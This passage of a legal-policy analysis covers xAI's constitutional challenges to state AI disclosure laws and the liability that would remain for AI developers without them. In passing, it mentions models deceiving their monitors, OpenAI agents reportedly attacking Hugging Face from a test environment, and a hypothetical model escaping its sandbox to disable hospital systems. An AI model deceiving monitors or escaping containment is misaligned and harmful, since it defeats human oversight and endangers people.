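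The judge was inclined to see the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the lenient test from *Zauderer* because the case was so far from the misleading advertising at issue there. He also thought it was too early to decide whether the law required more than necessary. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, which made it hard for him to find that xAI was likely to win.

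Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) points out that the denial was not a finding that the law is constitutional. Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits," according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). xAI could still win after a full trial with better evidence.

xAI appealed and told the Ninth Circuit that the ruling was "flawed from top to bottom," as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. It wants strict scrutiny and claims that California is discriminating against its viewpoint. California replied in July that the law serves an important interest in transparency (Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*).

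Two supporting briefs argued for a more lenient test than Bernal had applied. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, filed one on July 22. Its brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that courts should be lenient toward laws that give people accurate information about commercial products. It reasons that large AI companies control almost everything the public can learn about their systems. The institute's support for California is unusual because groups like it often oppose government control of speech.

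Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed the other brief with almost 30 co-signers, including First Amendment scholars and child-safety groups, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. LASST agrees with California that the court should apply rational-basis review, the most lenient standard. Its lawyer Ben Rashkovich also objects to intermediate review, saying it would encourage companies to keep seeking injunctions and that disclosure laws could stop and restart unpredictably.

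At the November 18 argument, the judges seemed skeptical of xAI and cited the drug-pricing and climate rulings, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). Judges' questions are only a rough guide to their votes, though they were a good guide in the climate case. In January, the panel in that case had asked the business groups how reporting data could be political, and asked California how SB 261's narrative reports could avoid being political.

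The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled on xAI's appeal as of early December 2026. The panel in the climate case took ten months to decide after argument, so a ruling for xAI or against it could come well into 2027.

Under the reasoning of the climate ruling, California should win at this stage. A description of training data consists mostly of facts about how the developer made its product. The law also requires developers to explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose. That takes a little judgment, but less than Oregon's requirement that a drug company justify a price increase. xAI's better argument is that the law requires more detail than buyers need, and Bernal left that question open.

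### Trade secrets and vagueness

xAI's other two claims matter less to the frontier-model laws. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without just compensation, and trade secrets can count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the EPA could owe compensation for using a pesticide maker's data after federal law had promised to keep it confidential. Monsanto could not make the same claim for data it submitted when it had no such promise.

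A company that invokes this protection has to identify a secret that the law would expose. AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary, and a statement that a developer used licensed books or synthetic text may reveal nothing valuable. A more precise description could reveal a trade secret, and AB 2013 has no express exemption for those. Even a successful claim might not block the law, because the usual remedy for a taking is compensation.

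The Oregon drug case shows how hard it is to win such a claim in advance. By December 2023, manufacturers had labeled more than 10,500 items in their reports as trade secrets, and Oregon had published none of them. State law let officials publish a trade secret if the public interest required it, and the manufacturers argued that any use of that power would be an unconstitutional taking. The Ninth Circuit unanimously rejected their general challenge. Judge Bea agreed because Oregon's trade-secret law had long contained a public-interest exception, so companies could not reasonably have expected absolute secrecy.

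The frontier-model laws give developers more protection because they allow redactions for trade secrets. A takings claim could still arise if a state rejected a redaction, such as one covering the exact method a developer uses to test for bioweapons knowledge. A court could then consider only the disputed secret in that document, and the rest of the law would stay in force.

The vagueness claim rests on the Fourteenth Amendment, which requires a law to give people fair notice of what it requires them to do. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes AB 2013's duty to publish a "high-level summary," which leaves room for argument about how much detail is enough. New York's requirement that developers describe their procedures "in detail" has the same weakness. Courts usually tolerate some imprecision in business regulation that carries only civil penalties, but they are stricter when a law affects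 speech. A state can reduce the problem by issuing guidance before it fines anyone, and New York's DIGIT already has the power to write rules.

### Facts, procedures and predictions in the frontier-model laws

The frontier-model laws contain several kinds of speech, and a court should not treat them all alike.

The basic transparency report is the easiest to defend. A model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions are facts about a product a company offers for sale. The Ninth Circuit would almost certainly treat them as commercial speech, and the lenient test might apply.

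A safety framework mostly describes procedures. A developer might write that it tests each model's ability to help make a virus and adds particular safeguards when a model passes a set score. These procedures resemble the existing policies that *X Corp.* suggested a state could require a platform to disclose. They also concern the company's own operations, as Scope 1 emissions do.

A developer would answer that the state chose the subject. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk and makes a company write about it, just as the social media law made X write about racism and misinformation. The company must also decide which capabilities are dangerous, which is partly a prediction. The states reply that a threshold of 50 deaths does not require anyone to take sides in a political dispute. That is reasonable, but the states' position is weaker because politicians disagree about how seriously to take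 these risks.

States can also argue that writing and following a safety plan is conduct rather than speech, and that governments often require emergency plans from factories and other dangerous businesses. The frontier-model statutes list the duties to write, follow and publish a framework separately, so a court could block publication and leave the other duties in force. Officials would then have to obtain the plan before they could check whether the company followed it, and the public could no longer check.

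The summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are the most vulnerable. Each summary includes facts, such as whether biologists using the model completed a task more often than biologists without it. But the developer must also judge what might happen after release. That judgment resembles the predictions about uncertain future conditions that SB 261 requires, and it is even more like the reports on children's safety that the Ninth Circuit blocked in 2024.

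The states can distinguish SB 261 on several grounds. A risk assessment concerns a specific product, buyers may use it to choose between models, and it predicts technical failure rather than future politics. They could also argue that a summary reports a conclusion the company has already reached for its own purposes. The Ninth Circuit did not explain which of SB 261's defects would have been enough by itself. If prediction alone makes speech noncommercial, the summary requirements are at serious risk of being struck down. If the problem was the combination of prediction, political controversy and a weak link to any transaction, they have a reasonable chance of surviving.

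Under strict scrutiny, publication requirements would probably fail even though preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. A court could point to narrower alternatives such as confidential reports to the state, voluntary publication, government testing or direct regulation of dangerous models. The judges in the climate disclosure case similarly observed that California could regulate emissions directly instead of requiring SB 261's reports. A developer that won on this ground might therefore end up with a stricter law, since the state may try to require a kill switch instead of a risk summary.

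Incident reports are different because developers send them to officials, who do not publish them. A developer reports when a model deceived its monitors and what the model did, much as a medical-device maker reports an injury to the Food and Drug Administration. The developer does not have to give an opinion on whether AI is dangerous, so the Oregon ruling helps the states a good deal. Reporting deception does require judgment, because a developer must report it only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A company disputing a fine could challenge that part of the definition without challenging the rest of the reporting duty.

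The confidential summaries of risk from internal use are harder to defend than incident reports. They contain predictions about models that may never go on sale, so they have little connection to a transaction. The 2024 ruling on children's safety shows that confidentiality does not guarantee a lenient test. Courts outside the Ninth Circuit might be more willing to treat these summaries as ordinary regulatory reports.

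Illinois's audit requirement compels little speech by the developer. Letting an auditor inspect documents is closer to a safety inspection than to speech, and the auditor writes the report. But the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, which may contain criticism it rejects. Illinois can argue that the report covers whether the developer kept its own promises, and that investors already rely on published audits of company accounts. The word "substantially" in the compliance test leaves room for opinion, but that opinion is about what the company did.

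Only SB 53 would come directly before the Ninth Circuit. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has been more favorable to disclosure laws, applying the lenient test to Vermont's labels for products containing mercury in 2001 and to New York City's calorie counts on menus in 2009. In 2006, the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, struck down a state rule requiring shops to put an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games, which it considered a matter of opinion. Illinois's risk summaries could face a similar objection, while its audits and incident reports are easier to distinguish from the sticker.

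### What a narrow or broad ruling would change

The Ninth Circuit could rule narrowly for California because xAI offered too few specifics, or narrowly for xAI because AB 2013 requires more detail about data than buyers need. Either way, the frontier-model laws would stay in force, and their opponents would learn little beyond how much evidence a challenger needs.

A broad ruling for xAI would hold that disclosures outside advertisements and sales offers are noncommercial speech, so laws requiring them must pass strict scrutiny. Transformer warns that such a ruling could endanger all three frontier-model laws. A broad ruling for California would apply the lenient test to factual disclosures about AI products even when they do not correct misleading advertising. The table shows the likely effects if other courts followed the same reasoning.

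| Duty | What it contains | Broad ruling for xAI | Broad ruling for California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report | Facts about a product | At risk | Safe |
| Published framework | The developer's procedures and some predictions | Publication probably blocked | Probably safe |
| Published risk summaries | Test results and predictions | Probably blocked | Still open to challenge |
| Incident reports | Facts, sent confidentially to officials | Probably safe | Safe |
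| Internal-use summaries | Predictions, sent confidentially to officials | Uncertain | Probably safe |
| Illinois audit | Inspection and a published outside opinion | Inspection survives; publication at risk | Probably safe |

The broad ruling for xAI is unlikely to come from the three judges who heard the appeal. A Ninth Circuit panel must normally follow the court's earlier published decisions, and the drug-pricing and climate rulings both treated some reports outside advertising as commercial speech. A larger Ninth Circuit panel or the Supreme Court could overrule those decisions. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which joined LASST's brief, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low," but that a loss for California could prevent both Congress and the states from requiring public transparency. He said this before the climate ruling, which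 made xAI's position harder.

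## What have the lawsuits changed so far?

xAI has challenged three state AI laws in federal court. California can still enforce AB 2013, its training-data law, while the Ninth Circuit considers xAI's appeal. Colorado and Minnesota have both had to stop enforcing the laws that xAI attacked, at least against xAI, although no judge has found either law unconstitutional. Colorado's attorney general agreed to wait while lawmakers rewrote the law, and an appeals court put Minnesota's on hold without explaining why.

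### Colorado's original law

Colorado enacted SB 24-205, usually called the Colorado AI Act, in May 2024. It required developers of "high-risk" AI systems, and businesses using them, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. High-risk systems are those that make or heavily influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, schooling and health care.

According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), the act also required developers to disclose how they tested for discrimination and reduced it. A bank that used AI to screen loan applications would have needed a risk-management program and a yearly assessment of the system's impact. But the act's definition of discrimination excluded using AI to widen a pool of applicants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination,"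 and that exemption became one of the main targets of the lawsuit.

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026, less than 12 weeks before the act was due to take effect. It made four main arguments:

- **Free speech:** xAI would have to retrain or constrain its Grok model to match Colorado's views on fairness, and would have to publish disclosures against its will.
- **Interstate commerce:** the act reached any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer built it, and might force companies to retrain models for the whole country.
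- **Vagueness:** terms such as "reasonable care" and "algorithmic discrimination" did not tell developers what to do.
- **Equal protection:** the diversity exemption allowed some discrimination by race and other characteristics while the act banned the rest.

### What the Justice Department argued, and what it left out

The Justice Department joined the case on April 24. It was the first time the department had intervened in a lawsuit against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*.

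The department's complaint made only the equal-protection argument, in two parts. First, the department argued that the act forced companies to discriminate. For example, if an AI hiring tool recommends 30 of every 100 men who apply and 20 of every 100 women, an employer worried about liability might adjust the tool until the rates matched. If the number of jobs is fixed, some men would then lose places because of their sex, which the department called intentional discrimination. Second, it argued that the diversity exemption openly permitted unequal treatment.

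The department did not adopt xAI's other three arguments, including the interstate-commerce argument, which could apply to the frontier-model laws. The equal-protection argument could not apply to those laws, because a duty to publish a safety plan has nothing to do with race or sex.

The department's right to join the case is limited in the same way. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general join a private lawsuit about unequal treatment by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, after certifying that the case is of general public importance. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted the request the same day because he had no discretion to refuse it under the statute. If a developer challenged SB 53 on free-speech grounds, the department would not have this right and would need the court's permission or another legal basis to join.

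### The pause

Weiser agreed on April 24 not to enforce the act for the time being. Law360's *X. AI LLC v. Weiser* (2026) reported that the pause would last while the state wrote its rules and lawmakers considered replacing the law. A magistrate judge turned the agreement into an order on April 27. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* gives its terms:

1. After Colorado adopts its final rules, xAI has 28 days to ask for a preliminary injunction, and to amend its complaint if necessary.
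2. Weiser may not start any enforcement, even an investigation, over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.
3. The same restriction covers any law that replaced the act in the 2026 legislative session.

The second term favors companies more than it first appears to. If a lender violates the replacement law in February 2027 and the court rules against xAI in June, the order, read literally, still bars Weiser from pursuing the violation because it occurred before the cutoff. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) describes the restriction more simply, as a delay in when enforcement can begin. Colorado would have good reason to ask the court to confirm that reading.

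The order also seems to protect companies besides xAI, because its text bars enforcement and doesn't name a company. Cooper and colleagues described it more narrowly, as a promise not to enforce the act against xAI. A rival developer might still have trouble enforcing the order, since it is not a party to the case.

In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026), a lawyer at the technology policy group TechFreedom, credits the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force with a win and writes that the court "fully blocked enforcement." The order did stop enforcement, but Weiser had agreed to it, and the magistrate judge approved it mainly because it would save everyone the cost of litigating. The judge did not rule on whether the act was constitutional.

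### The replacement

On May 14, 2026, less than three weeks after the order, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed the original act before it took effect. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) compares the two laws in detail.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Reasonable care | None |
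| Risk-management program | Required | None |
| Impact assessment | Every year | None |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Information for businesses using the system | Required | Required |
| Telling people that AI is involved | Required | Required |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Required | Required within 30 days |
| Human review after an adverse decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
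| Start date | June 30, 2026, after a postponement | January 1, 2027 |

Under the new law, a landlord who uses AI to reject a tenant must explain what the system did. If the tenant asks, the landlord must usually have a trained person reconsider the decision. The landlord no longer has to study whether the system rejects some groups more often than others, but ordinary anti-discrimination laws still apply to the rejection.

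Colorado adopted rules for the new law on November 19, 2026, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. Counting from that date, xAI has 28 days, until December 17, to seek an injunction. xAI could argue that the 28 days start later, because the rules do not become final until 20 days after publication. The April order does not cover what happens if xAI decides not to file. Since the restriction ends only after a ruling, Colorado would presumably have to ask the court to lift it.

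xAI has much less to attack now. Courts do not normally decide disputes over repealed provisions, and National Law Review considers many of its claims moot. Both of the Justice Department's arguments depended on the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which no longer exists. xAI could still object that the new notices compel speech, but a short factual notice to a rejected tenant is among the easiest kinds of disclosure for a state to defend.

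The pause is still valuable to businesses because the court order binds future enforcement decisions. Weiser's office has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that such a statement doesn't bind those decisions.

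### Did the lawsuit cause the rewrite?

Colorado's leaders had doubts about the act long before xAI sued. Polis expressed reservations when he signed it in 2024, and both he and Weiser warned that differing state rules could hurt the technology industry. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the act by five months, according to National Law Review. In March 2026, the month before xAI sued, Polis released language for a replacement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

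On the other hand, lawmakers had tried to amend the act before and had agreed only to delay it. SB 26-189 appeared a few days after the court order and passed within weeks. The lawsuit may have helped by making the old act look harder to defend. But lawmakers also faced pressure from the June 30 start date, and would have faced it without xAI's lawsuit.

xAI's lawsuit probably sped up or reinforced a change that Colorado already wanted. The evidence that it caused the enforcement pause is much stronger. Lawmakers chose January 1, 2027, as the new law's start date, and without the suit Weiser could have begun enforcing the law that day.

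A lawsuit would put less pressure on New York or Illinois. Hochul and Pritzker signed their frontier-model laws during the federal campaign against such laws, and neither state has a pending replacement bill from its governor. A state that wants to keep its law can refuse to agree to a pause, as Minnesota did.

### Minnesota and the cost of waiting

Minnesota's HF 1606 bans "nudification," the use of AI to turn a real person's photo into a nude or sexual image. It applies to website operators, software developers and others who let users make realistic images of an identifiable person that show intimate parts not shown in the original. The state can seek up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue for damages. The state senate passed it unanimously, and all but one house member supported it, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*.

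Governor Tim Walz signed the ban in May 2026, and it took effect on August 1. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27 and asked for emergency relief on July 29. The company argued that the ban restricted speech based on its content and covered too much lawful expression.

On July 31, U.S. District Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the ban. The challengers had waited nearly three months and filed three days before the deadline, which "suggests that harm is not immediate," Frank (2026) wrote in his *Order*. He cited an earlier Minnesota case in which a judge found that the plaintiffs could have sued on the day the state enacted the law. Frank had told the two sides to discuss leaving things as they were until he could hold a hearing, but they could not agree.

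Frank refused again on September 4, this time after a full hearing. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* gives xAI's delay as the main reason, along with the lack of irreparable harm. Frank also thought the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" toward the state. He did not decide whether the ban violated the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026).

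Ticong (2026) reported in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* that Minnesota's ban had changed Grok in the state before the September ruling. A company that fails to get an early injunction has to comply or risk fines, whatever a court decides later.

xAI appealed the same day, and on October 2 the Eighth Circuit granted an injunction for the duration of the appeal. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported that xAI had disputed Frank's finding of delay and pointed to Grok's "rigorous protections" against making such images. The appeals judges may have rejected Frank's view of the delay, or thought that the ban probably violated the First Amendment, or simply wanted to preserve the status quo. The order appears to have still been in force in early December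 2026.

### The Justice Department's other kind of filing

In August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in the Minnesota case, a way for the federal government to give its views without becoming a party. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department relied on Trump's December 2025 executive order. It objected that Minnesota's definition of an intimate part was broader than the federal one and would cover a fake image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. It also warned that excessive state measures could harm national and economic security.

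The swimming-pool example helps xAI because a ban that covers harmless pictures is easier to challenge as too broad. The comparison with federal law does not show preemption, because states may usually go further than a federal statute if it leaves them room to do so. The security warning is a policy argument rather than a legal one.

A statement of interest could still be more useful against the frontier-model laws than an intervention like the one in Colorado. Federal law lets the department send lawyers to any court where the United States has an interest, so it could file a statement in a developer's challenge to SB 53 without an equal-protection claim or standing of its own. But the judge could ignore the statement, and the department could not appeal if the developer lost.

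### Has anyone sued over the frontier-model laws?

None of xAI's three known challenges concerns SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. It is harder to establish that nobody else has sued over these laws. Transformer's 2026 article on the legal threat to them focused on xAI's case against AB 2013, which suggests there was no major direct challenge at the time. A complaint from a small company, or one filed in recent weeks, could easily have attracted little attention.

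Large developers have several plausible reasons to hold back, though companies rarely explain the lawsuits they didn't file.

Large developers would save little by getting the state laws struck down, because most of them already published safety frameworks and system cards before the laws required it. A constitutional case with appeals can cost millions of dollars, more than some companies would spend on compliance.

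A lawsuit would also look bad for the developer, which would be asking a court to let it withhold from the public how it prevents catastrophes, only months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta have asked for national standards instead, and the leading House bill contains many of the same duties, so a company that sued would be fighting duties that Congress may soon impose. Minnesota's nearly unanimous votes suggest that legislators see little political risk in regulating AI companies, although banning fake nude images is a much easier vote than requiring safety plans.

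Other developers lose little by waiting to sue. xAI is already testing in court how the Ninth Circuit treats compelled disclosures about AI, and others can read the ruling before deciding. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, recommended following that case because the complaint previews constitutional arguments. A developer that waits can still raise its objections in its defense if a state sues it.

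Once a state has started an enforcement case in its own courts, federal judges usually decline to interfere, under the doctrine of *Younger v. Harris* (1971). The developer would then have to argue its First Amendment defense before a state judge, with a fine already at stake.

### Who can sue

Federal courts decide only real disputes, so a challenger needs standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury that the defendant causes and that a court order would fix. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), an anti-abortion group wanted to criticize an Ohio congressman but feared prosecution under a state law against false campaign statements. The Supreme Court let the group sue. To sue before breaking a law, a challenger must plan to do something that the law arguably bans, have an arguable constitutional right to do it, and face a credible threat of enforcement.

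A large frontier developer could easily meet that test by saying it doesn't want to publish a framework. California's law already requires one, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

A smaller frontier developer might not have standing, because the main penalty clauses in the three laws do not apply to it. In *California v. Texas* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people challenging the federal requirement to buy health insurance lacked standing, because Congress had cut the penalty to zero. A state could make the same argument against a startup, so the companies with the most sympathetic complaints about paperwork would have the hardest time getting into court.

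Minnesota has also argued that xAI lacks standing. xAI's praise for its own safeguards could help the state, because the better Grok blocks nude images of real people, the less xAI has to fear from a ban on them. xAI can reply that the ban covers harmless images too, or that some users will always get around the safeguards and expose it to fines. Frank postponed the question of standing in September.

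The reach of an injunction also depends on which officials are sued. A suit against New York would need to name both the attorney general, who brings the large cases, and the head of the Department of Financial Services, whose DIGIT office can impose registration penalties. An order against one would not necessarily stop the other. In its challenge to Minnesota's ban, xAI sued only Ellison, and an injunction against him would not normally prevent a victim from suing xAI for damages.

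### Too early and too late

A claim must also be ripe, meaning that the dispute is definite enough for a court to decide. Some duties in the frontier-model laws pass this test before they start:

- The duty to publish a framework is certain, so a New York challenge was probably ripe as soon as Hochul signed the final law in March 2026.
- Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028, but the date is fixed, and a developer could argue that it has to prepare now.
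- A dispute over trade secrets is unlikely to be ripe until a state objects to a particular redaction.
- DIGIT's power to add reporting duties is not ripe for challenge until it proposes something.

Minnesota shows the opposite danger of waiting too long. If a claim was ripe on the day a governor signed the law, a judge can count the delay from that day. A developer that sued in early December 2026 to block the RAISE Act before January 1 would have waited more than eight months, nearly three times as long as xAI did. New York's federal courts could be strict about delay. In 1985 the Second Circuit overturned an injunction in a trademark dispute partly because the bank that won the injunction had waited about ten weeks to seek it. Courts are more forgiving in free-speech cases, where the Supreme Court has treated even a brief loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable harm. The Eighth Circuit's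 order also suggests that delay does not always defeat a request for an injunction.

Waiting to sue only affects emergency relief. A developer that sued over SB 53 today, 14 months after Newsom signed it, could still win at the end of the case, but it would probably have to comply until then.

### Whom an injunction protects

If one developer wins, the others may not benefit immediately. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited injunctions to what the plaintiffs need, so other people can benefit only incidentally. For example, if one neighbor sues and a judge orders a man to stop playing loud music at night, the whole street can sleep.

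An order about a safety plan has no such side effect, because New York can excuse one developer from publishing its plan and still require the others to publish theirs. A developer that won would then be the only large one without a published plan, which is another reason for a company that cares about its reputation not to sue alone.

The scope of Minnesota's injunction is uncertain for the same reason. Press reports describe the law as on hold, but according to Frank's order, xAI asked the court to bar enforcement "against xAI." If the Eighth Circuit granted only that request, other makers of image tools must still obey the ban and could face penalties of $500,000 for each violation.

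Companies can seek wider protection through a class action or a suit by a trade association. In a class action, a few plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position. Judges have used class actions to protect large groups since *CASA*, but they usually expect a class to have at least about 40 members, and there are probably fewer large frontier developers than that worldwide. A trade association could sue on behalf of its members, so no developer would have to be a named plaintiff, although some courts would require the association to identify at least one member that the law harms.

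A state can also agree to broader relief than a court could order. Colorado's pause appears to cover every business subject to its law, which is probably more than xAI could have won in court after *CASA*.

A published appeals-court opinion has a broader effect than an injunction. If the Ninth Circuit held that California could not require safety frameworks, every federal trial judge in the state would have to follow it, and the attorney general would have little reason to keep suing other developers. The Eighth Circuit's one-sentence order has no such effect because it gives no reasoning for other courts to follow.

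## Which liabilities would remain if the state frontier laws fell?

If all three frontier-model laws fell, developers would still have to obey the older state laws that govern every business. California has already sued OpenAI under two of them. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta claims that the July attack on Hugging Face broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and was a public nuisance, which California's Civil Code has covered since 1872. The duties that would disappear are mostly those that apply before anyone is hurt, such as publishing a safety framework and following it.

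### Negligence, product liability and public nuisance

Suppose the state frontier laws have fallen, and in 2028 an unreleased model escapes its test environment and shuts down a hospital's computers. A patient dies because nurses cannot see her allergy records.

Her family could sue the developer for negligence. They would have to prove that it owed her a duty of care and that its failure to take reasonable care caused her death. The duty would depend largely on whether the developer could have foreseen the danger. Bonta argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). A developer that had measured its model's hacking ability before the test would have trouble denying that it saw the risk.

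Negligence law provides much less compensation for lost income. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, the California Supreme Court ruled that local businesses could not recover lost profits from the gas company, because the leak had not injured anyone in those businesses or damaged their property. The same rule would apply to a pharmacy that lost a week of sales during the hospital shutdown, and lost business can be a large part of the cost of a cyberattack.

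If a criminal had used a released model to attack the hospital, the developer would blame the criminal. Courts do not always accept that defense, especially when the risk of such a crime is what made the company's conduct careless. OpenAI is already fighting suits of this kind. On November 25 it asked a Florida federal court to dismiss claims by survivors and victims' families over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that established law does not recognize them (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

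Product liability can be easier to prove because the seller of a defective product may have to pay for injuries even if it was careful. But the claimant has to show that an AI model is a product. In 1991, the Ninth Circuit ruled against two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia, holding that the ideas in a book are not a product. In 2025, a Florida federal judge let a family's product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. If a model explained how to grow a virus, its developer would argue that the explanation was an idea, and the victims would argue that the lack of a safeguard was a defect.

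The simpler problem for the hospital patient's family is that the developer had not released the model, and strict product liability generally covers products that a company has put on the market. The doctrine therefore fits a terrorist's misuse of a public chatbot better than a model's escape from a laboratory.

A public nuisance is something that endangers a community or a considerable number of people. A state can ask a court to remove the danger without waiting for a death. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

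Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. A California appeals court upheld liability against lead-paint makers in 2017 because they had promoted the paint for homes while knowing its dangers. In 2021, the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover making and selling lawful products. Bonta is suing in California, where precedent is more favorable to such claims, and he objects to how OpenAI tested its models as well as to what it sold.

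### The October 2026 lawsuits

States have used consumer-protection law against AI companies more than any other tool. An attorney general can usually win by showing that a company misled consumers or treated them unfairly, without having to prove that anyone died.

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, describes the shared allegation: OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while it rushed safety testing and let the product harm minors. All of the attorneys general except Arizona's Kris Mayes are Republicans. The states built on different statutes:

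- Arizona relies on its Consumer Fraud Act.
- Arkansas adds negligence, public nuisance, defective design and a children's privacy law.
- Montana uses its consumer privacy law, which restricts designs that keep minors online longer.
- Nebraska cites its Consumer Protection Act and its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, among others, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

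Most of this concerns children, flattery and bad medical advice. But one of Arizona's five counts is a frontier-safety claim under an ordinary consumer law. It alleges that OpenAI deceived consumers by failing to secure its test environments and hiding the hacking incidents that followed.

The states want civil penalties, damages and the deletion of children's data. They also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models share human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Arkansas seeks $10,000 per violation and a pause on testing advanced models (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). If a court counted each of 100,000 misled Arkansans as one violation, the penalty would be $1 billion, whereas SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.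 That figure is not a forecast, because courts have a lot of discretion over how to count violations.

OpenAI's spokesman answered that "no system is perfect" and pointed to the company's age-specific protections, as quoted in Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). As of early December 2026, no state has proved its allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on them. The usual rule for moving cases into federal court covers disputes between citizens of different states. A state is not a "citizen" under that rule, so the cases will probably stay in state courts, where the attorneys general want local juries.

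At least 11 states now have cases against OpenAI, including Florida, which sued in June, and California and Oregon, which sued in November. Florida also wants to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable. Oregon alleges that OpenAI's negligence and public nuisance caused it at least $2.035 billion in harm, and it also seeks civil penalties for willful trade-practice violations (Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026)). None of these claims depends on a frontier-model law, and most of these states don't have one.

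### A published safety framework as evidence

A company's false public statement about how it tests its models can be a deceptive practice whether or not a statute required the company to publish it. Likewise, the FTC has pursued companies since the late 1990s for breaking their own privacy promises, although no general federal law requires businesses to have a privacy policy.

California's false-advertising law can apply to statements made outside advertisements. In the 1990s Nike used press releases and letters to newspapers and universities to defend the treatment of workers in its Asian suppliers' factories. Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued, claiming the statements were false. In 2002 the California Supreme Court held that they were commercial speech, so the law applied to them. Nike settled before any trial on whether they were true. A safety framework on a developer's website looks at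 least as commercial, since business customers read it before they buy.

Bonta's case against OpenAI depends partly on this theory. He alleges that the company promised strict controls and constant oversight of its experimental models but did not follow its own internal policies. OpenAI's spokesman said the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it is a weak defense to a charge of misleading the public unless OpenAI had described the problem before the attack.

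Whether a statement in a framework can be attacked as false depends heavily on its wording. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to be false, while "Before any internal use, an outside laboratory tests each model's ability to help make a virus" is specific enough to be true or false. A promise about the future is harder to attack than a statement about current practice, because the company can say that it meant to keep the promise and later changed its plans.

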